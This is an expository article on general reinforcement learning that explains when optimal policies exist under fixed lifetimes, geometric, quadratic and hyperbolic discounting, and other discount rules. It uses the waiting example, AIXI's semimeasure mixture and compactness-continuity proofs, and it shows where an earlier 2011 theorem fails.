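# When optimal policies exist in general reinforcement learning, and how computable they are

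## The setting: histories, policies, rewards and discounts

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn to act from rewards. The agent chooses an action, and the environment's response includes a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Most of the theory treats environments as Markov decision processes, in which the next response depends only on the current state and the latest action. General reinforcement learning allows the next response to depend on everything that has happened since the start. The best-known agent in this setting is AIXI, an idealised and incomputable learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It still serves as a formal model of the most capable agent possible. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, at the far end of a continuum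 of machine intelligence.

Deciding which agent is best requires a rule for adding up rewards over a future that may never end. Some rules guarantee a best policy in every environment, but others allow environments where every policy has a better one, or where a policy's total reward is not a number. Even when a best policy exists, there may be no computer program that can follow it, and how uncomputable it is also depends on the rule.

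### The interaction loop

The agent and environment interact in steps t = 1, 2, 3, … At step t the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are its motor movements and the data it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

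A policy is a rule that gives an action for every finite history, including histories that the policy itself would never bring about, such as those that begin with an action it would not take. Some papers let a policy choose at random among actions. Policies here are deterministic, because choosing at random does not increase the best achievable value in a known environment. The value of a random choice is an average of the values of the actions, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them.

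An environment ν gives, for each history and each next action, the probability of each possible next percept. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of a whole run of percepts in response to a run of actions:

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · ν(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ)

The double bar separates the environment's percepts from the agent's actions. In the product, no percept depends on a later action. Once the policy is fixed too, every history has a definite probability, so the expected reward at any step is defined.

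In a Markov decision process with discounting, the best policy that looks only at the current state does at least as well as any policy that uses the entire history (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). In general reinforcement learning, no shorter summary can replace the history. The agent may never meet the same situation twice, and one early mistake may prevent it from getting any later reward.

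The model also places the agent outside its environment, and the environment can affect the agent only through percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game's computation. The standard setting also assumes that there are finitely many actions and percepts and that every reward lies between 0 and 1.

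### Adding up an endless stream of rewards

If the interaction never ends, the sum of rewards is a poor measure of success. A policy that earns 1 at every step and one that earns 1/2 at every step both have an infinite total, so the sum cannot rank them. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives this as one reason not to sum the rewards of an immortal agent. Three common approaches avoid this problem.

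A fixed lifetime puts weight 1 on every reward up to some step m and weight 0 on every later reward, so the sum is finite. But someone has to choose m in advance, and Hutter (2006) points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that how long people let a system run often depends on how well it performs.

Average reward avoids the choice of a discount by taking the limit of the mean of the first m rewards as m goes to infinity. But no finite stretch of rewards affects this limit, and the limit may not exist, because the means can oscillate forever.

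Discounting multiplies each reward by a weight before adding. The weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … are non-negative and summable, meaning that their sum is finite. Since no reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed the sum of the weights. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in economics in 1937. The most common form is geometric discounting, where γₜ = γᵗ for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the total finite, but it also imposes a preference between earlier and later rewards that may not be part of the task.

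A fixed lifetime is, formally, a summable discount sequence that happens to reach zero, so one definition of value covers both. Write Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + … for the weight that remains from step t onwards. The value of policy π in a given environment, after a history h that ends just before step t, is

V(π, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … | h ]

where E is the expectation over everything that may happen from then on. If no weight remains, so that Γₜ = 0, the value is 0 by convention. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every age. Without the division, a policy that earns the same reward forever would seem to get worse as the agent aged, merely because less weight was left. The value can also be unrolled one step at a time. If h′ is the history after step t, then

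V(π, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[ γₜrₜ + Γₜ₊₁ · V(π, h′) | h ]

This is the Bellman equation, and it needs no Markov assumption because h′ contains the entire past. The formula counts every reward the agent receives, even if the interaction later stops. Hutter's original definition of value for AIXI with an infinite future counted only histories that go on forever. The two definitions agree in any environment that never stops.

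The effective horizon of a discounting agent, which has no last step, is the number of steps until the remaining weight falls to at most a small chosen fraction ε of its current value. This is the smallest k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε. Leike and Hutter both tabulate it for a range of discounts, three of which appear here.

| Discount | Weight at step t | Weight left from step t on | Effective horizon (rounded up) |
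|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime m (t ≤ m) | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − t + 1 | (m − t + 1)(1 − ε) |
| Geometric | γᵗ | γᵗ/(1 − γ) | log ε / log γ |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t + 1)) | 1/t | t(1/ε − 1) |

With geometric weights and γ = 0.95, half of the remaining weight falls on the next 14 steps and 99 per cent on the next 90, whatever the agent's age. With quadratic weights, the horizon grows with the agent's age, so half of the remaining weight lies in the next 10 steps at step 10 and in the next 1,000 at step 1,000. Hutter finds this somewhat appealing and compares it to people, who at age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead.

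Cutting off the infinite sum of discounted rewards at the effective horizon changes the normalised value by at most ε, so what the agent does in the very distant future has very little effect on the value now. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) states this bound for geometric weights, but it holds for any summable sequence of weights. There is no such bound for plain sums or long-run averages.

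### What it means for a policy to be optimal

The optimal value V*(h) is the least upper bound of V(π, h) over all policies π. A policy π is optimal if V(π, h) = V*(h) at every history h, and ε-optimal if V(π, h) is within ε of V*(h) at every history. The optimal value may exist even when no optimal policy does, because a set need not contain its least upper bound. For example, the least upper bound of the numbers 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on is 1, but none of them equals 1.

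The words "at every history" matter more in the second definition than in the first. As Leike observes, a policy that attains the optimal value from the start must also take optimal actions at every history it can reach. But a policy that is only within ε of the optimal value at the start may behave very badly later, provided the bad behaviour comes late enough, or is unlikely enough, to lower the value at step 1 by less than ε.

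It is easy to confuse whether every policy has a defined value, whether some policy attains the least upper bound of those values, and whether a program can compute such a policy's action from a history. If value is defined as an average, the average can fail to converge, which leaves nothing to maximise. Even when every policy has a value, there may be no policy that attains the bound, and a policy that does attain it may not be computable. Lattimore and Hutter proved that an optimal policy exists in every environment under the three standard conditions and a summable discount. Their theorem does not address whether that policy is computable. The arithmetical hierarchy, which logicians use to rank unsolvable problems, can classify how far a policy is from being computable.

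### AIXI and environments that may stop

An agent that knows its environment only needs to plan. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, name two such agents. AIMU is optimal in a given environment μ that is a probability measure, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts always add up to 1. AINU is optimal in a given environment ν, where these probabilities need not add up to 1.

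AIXI does not know its environment. It starts from a list of candidates, gives each candidate ν a positive weight w(ν), and merges them into a single mixture environment ξ:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

AIXI is the optimal policy in the mixture ξ. It has no separate learning rule. As the history grows, the candidates that gave high probability to the percepts received make up more of the mixture. The initial weights usually favour simpler environments. A common choice is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν. Kim and Lee define AIXI for any countable list of environments. In the classical version, the list contains every lower semicomputable environment, meaning one for which some program can compute estimates of each probability that rise towards the true value, but without any way to tell how close they are.

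Many of these environments are semimeasures rather than probability measures, so the probabilities of the next percept can add up to less than 1. We can picture an environment as a program that reads the agent's actions, tosses coins and prints percepts. Suppose that after some history the program has a 1/2 probability of entering an endless loop in which it prints nothing. The probabilities of the possible next percepts then add up to 1/2, and with the remaining probability no further percept arrives.

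Lost probability can change which policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment with one safe action and one dangerous one. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the safe action gives reward 1/2 each time. The dangerous action gives reward 1, but each time the agent picks it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. Suppose the discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking the safe action then has value 1/2. Always taking the dangerous action has a lower value despite its larger reward, because the reward of step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ and arrives with probability 2⁻ᵗ, which gives 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

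The meaning of the lost probability is open to dispute. It is usually read as the probability that the environment has ended or the agent has died. Leike and Hutter adopt this reading informally and note that their proofs do not need it. Wyeth and Hutter find it just as natural to say that a candidate makes no further predictions, in which case the lost probability represents ignorance. They know of no strong argument that it corresponds to a chance of death.

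No algorithm can pick out the candidates that never stop producing percepts, although keeping only those would be simpler. For any computer program P, we can build an environment that first runs P and, if P halts, prints the same percept forever. This environment is a probability measure if P halts, and otherwise it never prints anything. An algorithm that could sort measures from semimeasures would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Approximating the mixture requires a list of its members, and the available list, which contains all programs, includes the defective ones.

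The mixture ξ is a weighted sum that gives every candidate positive weight, so if any candidate loses probability, ξ does too. This makes ξ only a semimeasure. AIXI is therefore a special case of AINU but not of AIMU, and results that hold only for probability measures do not apply to it.

### The waiting example

A much simpler environment, deterministic and fully known to the agent, is enough to distinguish the rules for adding up rewards. The agent has two actions, wait and take. Waiting gives a reward of 0. The first time the agent takes, at step k, it receives k/(k + 1), and every later reward is 0. The available reward is 1/2 at step 1, then 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, rising at every step but never reaching 1. Because actions after the first take don't affect the reward, a policy amounts to a choice of k or to waiting forever.

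This version comes from Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*. Hutter used the rewards (k − 1)/k in 2006, and Wyeth and Hutter use 1 − 1/t, which is the same sequence started one step earlier, at 0. The example needs infinitely many different rewards, which a finite set of percepts would exclude. Lattimore and Hutter allow them by requiring only the set of observations to be finite and letting the history and the action together determine the reward, so each action still has only finitely many possible outcomes.

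## How to show that an optimal policy exists

Whether the waiting example has a best policy depends on how fast the weights fall. With geometric weights 0.9ᵏ, taking at step k is worth 0.9ᵏ · k/(k + 1). (We skip dividing by the total weight, which would scale every policy's value by the same factor.) Taking at steps 1 to 5 is worth about 0.45, 0.54, 0.547, 0.525 and 0.492, so the agent does best to take at step 3.

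There are infinitely many policies, but comparing five values is enough to find an optimal one. An agent that takes the reward at step 6 or later receives less than 1, weighted by at most 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531, so it cannot reach 0.547. The general existence proof also relies on the fact that, after a late enough step, no policy can gain more than a small amount.

Lattimore and Hutter say only that the best step at which to take is finite for every γ below 1, but comparing neighbouring steps identifies it. Waiting from step k to step k + 1 multiplies the value by γ(k + 1)²/(k(k + 2)), which exceeds 1 when (k + 1)² < 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, steps 9 and 10 tie for best, and with γ = 0.999, step 31 is best. Under quadratic weights, taking at step k is worth 1/(k + 1)², so the agent should take immediately.

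### The theorem and its tail condition

In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the sets of actions and observations are finite, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the distant future matters less and less. To state the last condition exactly, write

σₜ = sup over all π of E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … ]

where sup stands for the least upper bound. This is the most discounted reward that policies can expect from step t onwards, judged from the start of the interaction. The tail condition is that σₜ tends to 0 as t grows.

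The definition of σₜ deliberately does not divide by Γₜ. A policy that earns 1 at every step has a normalised value of 1 at every age, so a condition on normalised values would exclude even a simple environment where such a policy exists.

If the weights are summable, the tail condition holds in every environment. No reward exceeds 1, so σₜ is at most Γₜ, which tends to 0 because it is the tail of a convergent sum. An optimal policy therefore exists whatever the environment's dynamics.

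If the weights are not summable, the tail condition restricts the environment. Lattimore and Hutter mention the case of no discounting, γₜ = 1, which Shane Legg and Hutter had defended on the ground that an environment can itself favour early rewards by making later ones smaller. An environment whose reward at step t never exceeds 2⁻ᵗ satisfies the condition. Limiting the total reward is not enough. In the waiting example, the total never exceeds 1, but σₜ = 1 at every t because the agent can always wait longer.

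The least upper bound over policies is essential. In their 2011 paper, Lattimore and Hutter required only that each policy's tail tend to 0 separately. The undiscounted waiting example meets that weaker condition, because a policy that takes at step k earns nothing afterwards and a policy that waits forever earns nothing. But the example has no optimal policy, since taking at step k + 1 always beats taking at step k. The 2011 theorem is therefore false as stated, and the stronger condition in the later paper repairs it.

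### The proof

The proof treats policies as points in a space and the value as a function on that space. If the space is compact and the function is continuous, the function has a maximum.

We first need a distance between policies. Lattimore and Hutter let T be the first step at which two policies choose different actions for some history up to that step. The distance is e^(−T), or 0 if the policies never differ. Two policies that agree for the first hundred steps are therefore very close, however different they are later.

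Compactness means here that every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy. Lattimore and Hutter derive compactness from the space's total boundedness and completeness, but a direct argument is easier to picture. In an environment with two actions and two observations, there is 1 history before step 1, 4 before step 2 and 16 before step 3. A policy therefore has to specify 21 actions for the first three steps, so policies can begin in 2²¹ = 2,097,152 different ways.

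That number is finite, so in any infinite sequence of policies, infinitely many share the same first three steps. Among these, infinitely many also share the fourth step, and so on. If we choose one policy at each stage, always further along the sequence, we get a subsequence whose action at every history eventually stops changing. These final actions define the limit, which is a policy because any rule that gives an action for every history is a policy. In the waiting example, the policies "take at step 1", "take at step 2" and so on converge to "wait forever".

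Continuity means that policies close to each other have values close to each other. Suppose π and π′ agree at every step before t. Up to then they produce the same histories with the same probabilities, so their expected rewards before step t are equal. Their values can differ only by what they earn from step t onwards, which for each of them lies between 0 and σₜ. Without normalisation, this gives

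|V(π) − V(π′)| ≤ σₜ

and the right-hand side tends to 0 by the tail condition. This step also explains why the 2011 condition fails. As t grows, π′ has to be a different policy each time, so it does not help to know that the tail of any one fixed policy vanishes.

The extreme value theorem completes the proof. Xia, Guo and Cao (2020) write out the argument behind it in *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes*. Some sequence of policies has values that approach the least upper bound. By compactness, a subsequence converges to a policy π*. By continuity, the value of π* is the limit of the values along that subsequence, which is the least upper bound. They study long-run average costs, for which the space of policies is still compact but one has to check continuity separately for each problem.

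This proof gives no method for finding π*. It relies on knowing which beginnings are shared by infinitely many policies in a sequence, and no finite amount of inspection reveals that.

Wyeth and Hutter use a similar argument to prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function, even if it is not a sum of rewards. A utility function assigns a number to every history, and it is continuous if a long enough beginning of the history determines that number to any desired accuracy. For example, the largest single discounted reward γₜrₜ in a history is continuous if the weights γₜ tend to 0. A utility that is 1 if the agent ever receives the full reward and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because after any finite beginning without the full reward, that reward could still come later.

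### From the first step to every history

Lattimore and Hutter's last step maximises the value only at the start of the interaction. For summable weights, a short additional argument extends the result to every history.

Let W*(h) = Γₜ · V*(h) be the optimal value without normalisation after a history h that ends just before step t. After each possible next percept the agent can continue with a different plan, so

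W*(h) = max over actions a of E[ γₜrₜ + W*(h′) | h, a ]

where h′ is the history one step later. With finitely many actions, some action attains the maximum. Let π be a policy that chooses such an action at every history. Applying the equation repeatedly up to a later step n gives

W*(h) = E[ γₜrₜ + … + γₙ₋₁rₙ₋₁ | h ] + E[ W*(hₙ) | h ]

where hₙ is the history just before step n, and both expectations assume that the agent follows π. The last term is at most Γₙ, which tends to 0 as n grows. What remains is the expected discounted reward of π, so π attains the optimal value at h. Since h was arbitrary, π is optimal everywhere.

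The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of the next percept add up to 1, which is not true of AIXI's mixture environment. We can fix this by adding a percept that means "the interaction has ended", giving it the missing probability and setting every later reward to 0. This leaves each policy's value unchanged under the value formula that counts every reward received, because the agent receives no reward after the end in either version. Wyeth and Hutter credit Martin, Everitt and Hutter with rigorously proving this equivalence in 2016. AINU and AIXI are therefore well defined for any summable discount.

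### A checklist for discount sequences

To test whether an optimal policy exists for given rewards and weights, we can ask four questions in order:

1. Does the agent have finitely many actions to choose from at each step?
2. Do all rewards lie between 0 and 1, or between some other fixed limits?
3. Is the sum of the weights finite? If so, an optimal policy exists in every environment, and there is nothing more to check.
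4. If the sum is infinite, does σₜ tend to 0 in the particular environment?

Hutter notes that replacing r with (r − a)/(b − a) brings rewards between other limits a and b into the range from 0 to 1. In an environment that never stops, this rescaling does not change which policy is best.

The table applies the question about the sum to six discounts. The first five come from Hutter, who sets the effective horizon at the point where half of the remaining weight is left. The sixth, the hyperbolic discount, comes from Lattimore and Hutter. Economists often use it to describe how people choose between earlier and later rewards. The numbers for step 100 assume a lifetime of m = 1,000, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.5.

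| Discount | Weight at step t | Tail sum Γₜ | Steps until half the tail is left | The same, at step 100 | Optimal policy in every environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − t + 1 | (m − t + 1)/2 | 451 | Yes |
| Geometric | γᵗ | γᵗ/(1 − γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 14 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t + 1)) | 1/t | t | 100 | Yes |
| Power, δ > 0 | t^(−1−δ) | about t^(−δ)/δ | about (2^(1/δ) − 1) · t | about 300 | Yes |
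| Near-harmonic, from t = 2 | 1/(t ln² t) | about 1/ln t | about t² | about 9,800 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, κ > 0 | 1/(1 + κ(t − 1)) | infinite | none | none | No |

A fixed lifetime is the easiest case. Only finitely many beginnings affect the value, so one could in principle compare them all.

Near-harmonic weights barely pass the test. Their tail sum falls so slowly that an agent at step 100 would have to look about 10²⁰⁰ steps ahead to cover 99 per cent of the remaining weight. An optimal policy still exists, because the proof requires only that the tail sum tend to zero, however slowly.

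Hyperbolic weights fail the existence test because their sum grows without limit, roughly like (ln t)/κ. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising the denominator to a power β slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite and changes the weights little over short delays. The table uses the weights of an agent at step 1. Hyperbolic discounting restarts at the agent's current age, which can make the agent change its plans, but the test applies to one sequence of weights at a time.

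Many environments still have an optimal policy under the sequences marked "no" in the last column, such as any environment that gives no reward after step 10. But for every sequence with an infinite sum, some environment has no optimal policy. Lattimore and Hutter do not prove this, but we can adapt the waiting example to show it. After the agent takes at step k, the environment spreads rewards over the following steps until their discounted total is exactly k/(k + 1). Rewards no larger than 1 are enough to reach this total, because the weights after step k still have an infinite sum. Taking at step k is then always worse than taking at step k + 1, and waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is optimal. Thus, with finitely many actions and rewards between 0 and 1, every environment has an optimal policy exactly when the weights have a finite sum.

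### Rewards that grow over time

The theorem assumes rewards of at most 1, but a limit that rises with time may be enough. Suppose that the reward at step t lies between 0 and Bₜ, and that the sum

γ₁B₁ + γ₂B₂ + γ₃B₃ + …

is finite. Then σₜ cannot exceed the part of this sum from step t onwards, which tends to 0, so the same proof works. Lattimore and Hutter do not state this version, but it follows from their theorem by a change of units. Divide each reward by Bₜ and multiply its weight by Bₜ. The products stay the same, the new rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the new weights γₜBₜ are summable. Rewards between −Bₜ and Bₜ are also allowed, except that the difference between the values of two policies that agree before step t can then be twice as large as the tail.

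How much growth this permits depends on the discount. With weights 0.9ᵗ, rewards may grow like t², since the weighted sum of the limits is then 1,710. They may also grow by 10 per cent at every step, because 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 is below 1, but not by 12 per cent, because 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008 is above 1. Quadratic weights allow less growth. Rewards may grow like the square root of t, but not in proportion to t, because the sum is then infinite.

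Economic models often need unbounded rewards, because wealth can grow indefinitely. *On the expected total reward with unbounded returns for Markov decision processes* (Dufour and Genadot, 2017) discusses a model by Anna Jaśkiewicz and Andrzej Nowak that uses the same kind of growth condition. In it, a person consumes part of their capital each period, the rest grows at a constant rate, and a random but limited income is added. If capital grows by 5 per cent per period and the utility of consumption is its square root, utility cannot grow by a factor of more than about √1.05 per period. The discounted sum of utilities is then finite for any discount factor below 1/√1.05, or about 0.976.

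Large losses are less of a problem than large gains. Dufour and Genadot's general theorem needs a tail condition only for gains. Over any stretch of steps that starts late enough, every policy's expected total reward must be at most a small positive number, but it can be arbitrarily negative. This is enough because the extreme value theorem also holds when continuity is replaced by upper semicontinuity, which here means that the expected total reward does not drop suddenly at a limit policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this more general form of the theorem.

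Therefore, an agent with finitely many actions and percepts has an optimal policy even without discounting if its rewards are all zero or negative. Delaying a penalty forever avoids it, so endless delay doesn't hurt this agent as it would hurt one that forfeits a positive reward by waiting.

### Infinitely many percepts

An optimal policy exists if there are finitely many actions and countably many possible percepts, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the weights are summable. Lattimore and Hutter write that without finite sets of actions and observations one would have to settle for ε-optimal policies, but under these conditions the set of observations does not need to be finite.

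Their own proof does not cover this case, because the space of policies is no longer compact under their distance. Suppose the first percept can be any whole number, and let πₙ be the policy that chooses action b after percept n and action a at every other history. Any two of these policies disagree at step 2, so they are all e^(−2) apart and no subsequence converges.

A different distance solves the problem. There are only countably many finite histories, so we can number them h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and let a disagreement at hᵢ add 0.1ⁱ to the distance. Xia and colleagues use this distance for policies on countably many states. The policies πₙ now converge to the policy that always chooses a, because their only disagreement with it moves further down the list as n grows. Compactness follows as before, by going through the histories one at a time. Infinitely many policies in any sequence share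 an action at h₁, infinitely many of those share an action at h₂, and so on.

Continuity is harder to prove, because nearby policies may now disagree at an early but improbable history. Given a policy π and a small ε, choose a step n with Γₙ ≤ ε. Then choose a finite set F of histories, all shorter than n steps and containing every prefix of its members, such that under π the interaction stays within F until step n with probability at least 1 − ε. Such a set exists because the probabilities of countably many histories add up to at most 1, so finitely many of them account for nearly all of it.

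Now let π′ agree with π on F, as every policy close enough to π does. Both policies stay within F with the same probability and earn the same rewards there. Outside F, each can earn at most ε · Γ₁ before step n and at most ε from step n onwards. Their values therefore differ by at most ε(Γ₁ + 1), which we can make as small as we like. So the value is continuous, and the extreme value theorem applies.

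The argument for optimality at every history proves the same result without defining a distance between policies. It needs the tail to vanish, and it needs finitely many actions so that some action attains the maximum at each step. There can be infinitely many percepts, because the expectation can be an infinite sum. Dufour and Genadot's theorem, which allows probabilities that depend on the whole history, also covers this case.

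Their theorem extends to uncountable sets of percepts, such as all the real numbers in an interval. For these sets, the probability distribution over whole histories that a policy produces is easier to work with than the policy itself. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) traces this approach to Manfred Schäl, who proved in 1975 that the set of these distributions is compact when the set of actions is compact and certain continuity conditions hold. A finite set of actions is always compact, and so is a closed interval, such as the possible settings of a dial, but an infinite list of separate actions is not. In 1989 Erik Balder extended Schäl's result to agents whose available actions depend on the history.

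## How existence fails when an assumption is dropped

The existence theorem still holds with infinitely many percepts. It fails when we drop discounting, allow infinitely many actions, or let rewards grow without limit, and very simple environments are enough to show this.

### No discounting

Without discounting, the waiting example has no optimal policy, even though no policy can earn more than 1 in total. An optimal policy is still missing if there are only two possible rewards instead of infinitely many. Suppose an agent that takes at step k receives 1 with probability k/(k + 1) and 0 otherwise. Every policy then has the same expected total as before, so none is optimal.

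The space of policies is still compact, but the value is no longer continuous. Policies that wait longer and longer before taking the reward have values that rise towards 1, but they converge to the policy that waits forever, which has value 0.

The other proof, which builds an optimal policy from actions that maximise the Bellman equation, also fails. The optimal value is 1 however long the agent has waited, because it can always wait longer. Taking the reward at step k gives only k/(k + 1), so waiting is the only maximising action. An agent that knows the optimal values exactly and always chooses the maximising action therefore waits forever and earns nothing. A summable discount prevents this because the value still to come shrinks to zero.

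We also cannot find a best policy by solving the problem for increasingly long lifetimes. An agent with a fixed lifetime m takes at step m and earns m/(m + 1), and as m grows these policies converge to waiting forever. Weakening geometric discounting leads to the same limit. With γ = 0.999999, steps 999 and 1,000 tie for best, and the best step grows without bound as γ approaches 1. *Conditions for Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Schäl, 1975) studies when the limit of policies that are optimal for n steps is itself optimal. Its convergence condition on expected total rewards covers discounted rewards and unbounded losses. It cannot cover undiscounted gains in general, because the waiting example has no optimal policy.

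An optimal policy can also exist without an explicit discount if the environment makes delay risky. Suppose that each time the agent waits, the offer disappears for good with probability 0.01. Taking the offer at step k then has expected value 0.99^(k−1) · k/(k + 1). Up to a constant factor, this is the discounted value for γ = 0.99, so taking the offer at step 9 or 10 is optimal, and the tail condition holds without discounting. Lattimore and Hutter use the same link to justify geometric discounting, which suits an agent that dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and does not care what happens afterwards.

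### Why the tail condition must be uniform

The 2011 condition applies to each policy's tail separately. It means only that every policy has a finite value, because the tail of a sum of non-negative rewards tends to 0 exactly when the sum is finite. Lattimore and Hutter defended it as necessary for the value function to exist, which is correct if values must be finite. But finite values do not guarantee a largest one, just as every whole number is finite but there is no largest whole number. The later condition is uniform. For any small δ, there must be a single step, the same for all policies, after which no policy's expected remaining reward exceeds δ.

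Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 proof that the value is continuous compares two policies that agree before step t, then lets t go to infinity as if both policies stayed fixed. But "wait forever" and "take at step 100" agree for only 99 steps, and their values differ by 100/101. "Take at step 1,000" agrees with "wait forever" for 999 steps, but their values differ by 1,000/1,001. The difference in value grows as the policies agree for longer, whereas continuity would require it to shrink to zero.

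The 2011 paper contains everything needed for this counterexample. Lattimore and Hutter allow undiscounted rewards in any environment that meets their condition, and they present the waiting example shortly afterwards, but they use it only to compare a moving horizon with geometric discounting.

The waiting example also refutes another theorem in that paper, which treats the agent's choice at each step as the move of a separate player. According to the theorem, some policy leaves no single player able to gain by deviating, whatever has happened so far. But in the waiting example, some player can gain by deviating from any policy. If no player plans to take, the first player gains by taking. Otherwise, suppose the player at step k plans to take. If any later player also plans to take, the player at step k gains by waiting. If no later player does, the player at step k + 1 would get 0 by waiting,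 so that player gains by taking. In the journal version, Lattimore and Hutter assume the uniform condition in both theorems.

Without the uniform condition, there may not even be an ε-optimal policy, as Lattimore and Hutter remark without giving an example. The waiting example does not show this, but a small change to it does. Suppose an agent that takes at step k receives a reward of 1 at each of the next k steps and nothing afterwards. Without discounting, this policy earns k. Every policy has a finite value, so the 2011 condition holds, but the values have no upper limit, so no policy is ε-optimal for any ε.

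### Optimal policies without the tail condition

An environment can have an optimal policy without satisfying Lattimore and Hutter's condition. The journal version of their paper calls the restriction that the condition places on environments "necessary to guarantee the existence of an optimal policy", which is false if it means that every environment with an optimal policy satisfies the condition. Suppose that the agent can take a single undiscounted reward, which is 1 at step 1 and 1/2 at any later step. From every step t after the first, some policy still earns 1/2, so σₜ = 1/2 and the tail condition fails. Taking the reward at step 1 is nevertheless optimal. A function can have a maximum without being continuous, and the value here is not continuous, because policies that take the reward later and later are all worth 1/2 but converge to waiting forever, which is worth 0.

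The remark is correct if it is read as the weaker claim that, when the weights have an infinite sum, guaranteeing an optimal policy requires some restriction on environments. For every such sequence of weights, some environment has no optimal policy. The tail condition is a sufficient restriction, but it is stricter than necessary.

The condition is too strict because it covers all policies, including those that earn late rewards but are far from optimal. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, rewards are non-negative and the optimal value V* is finite, then a policy that is optimal from the start exists exactly when there is a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, π₃, … whose values approach V* and whose tails vanish uniformly. The tails vanish uniformly if for every δ > 0 there is a step t such that every policy in the sequence has an expected total reward of at most δ from step t onward.

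To prove this, suppose that there is such a sequence. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a policy π*. Choose δ and the corresponding t. Far enough along the subsequence, πₙ agrees with π* before step t, so both earn the same in that period. This gives

V(π*) ≥ V(πₙ) − δ

because πₙ earns at most δ from step t onwards and π* cannot earn less than 0 there. Letting n grow gives V(π*) ≥ V* − δ. Since δ can be as small as we like, π* is optimal. Conversely, if an optimal policy exists, we can repeat it forever, and the resulting sequence meets the condition.

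In the environment that offers 1 now or 1/2 later, every policy in the sequence can be "take at step 1". In the undiscounted waiting example, policies whose values approach 1 must take the reward later and later, so their tails cannot vanish uniformly.

When the tail condition fails, there may be a policy that is optimal from the start but none that is optimal at every history. Suppose that the agent can take a single reward, either 1 at step 1 or k/(2k + 2) at any later step k. Taking the reward immediately is best. But if the agent has waited once, by mistake or because someone else controlled its first action, the available rewards are 1/3, 3/8, 2/5 and so on, which rise towards 1/2 without reaching it, so no continuation is optimal. This cannot happen with a summable discount and finitely many actions.

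### Infinitely many actions

Suppose the agent can choose any positive whole number n at step 1 and receives a reward of 1 − 1/n, and all later rewards are 0. No choice is best, because n + 1 always gives a larger reward than n. Discounting does not help, since it multiplies the step 1 reward by the same factor for every choice.

In this case the value is still continuous, but the space of policies is not compact. Any two policies that choose different numbers disagree at step 1, so a sequence of policies that choose ever larger numbers has no convergent subsequence. The argument from the Bellman equation also fails, because no action attains the maximum.

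Leike considers finite sets of actions natural because they ensure that an agent emits only a finite amount of information at each step. Under this limit, the agent could type its number one digit at a time and then press an end key to get the reward. It would have eleven actions, and larger numbers would take longer to type. With weights 0.9ᵗ, the best one-digit number is 9, worth 0.9² · 8/9 = 0.72. The best two-digit number is 99, worth 0.9³ · 98/99 ≈ 0.722, and the best three-digit number is worth about 0.655. Every longer number is worth less than 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the optimal policy is to type 99 and press the end key.

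The number of actions may still grow over time. If the agent has 10ᵗ actions at step t, it has only finitely many at each history, so the space of policies remains compact and a summable discount still guarantees that an optimal policy exists.

Leike also suggests compact sets of actions as a possible replacement for finite ones, but compactness alone does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Suppose an agent can set a dial to any number x from 0 to 1 inclusive. If each setting x gives a reward of x, then x = 1 is optimal. If the reward at x = 1 is changed to 0, no setting is optimal, because any setting below 1 can be improved by moving closer to 1. Such jumps cannot occur when rewards and percept probabilities depend continuously on the action.

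### Unbounded rewards

Now suppose that the agent can take a reward only once and that the reward at step k is 2ᵏ. If step k has weight 0.9ᵏ, taking the reward then is worth 1.8ᵏ, which is about 10 at step 4 and 357 at step 10. These values have no upper limit, so no policy is optimal. If the weight is 0.4ᵏ instead, taking the reward at step k is worth 0.8ᵏ, so the agent should take it at step 1, for a value of 0.8.

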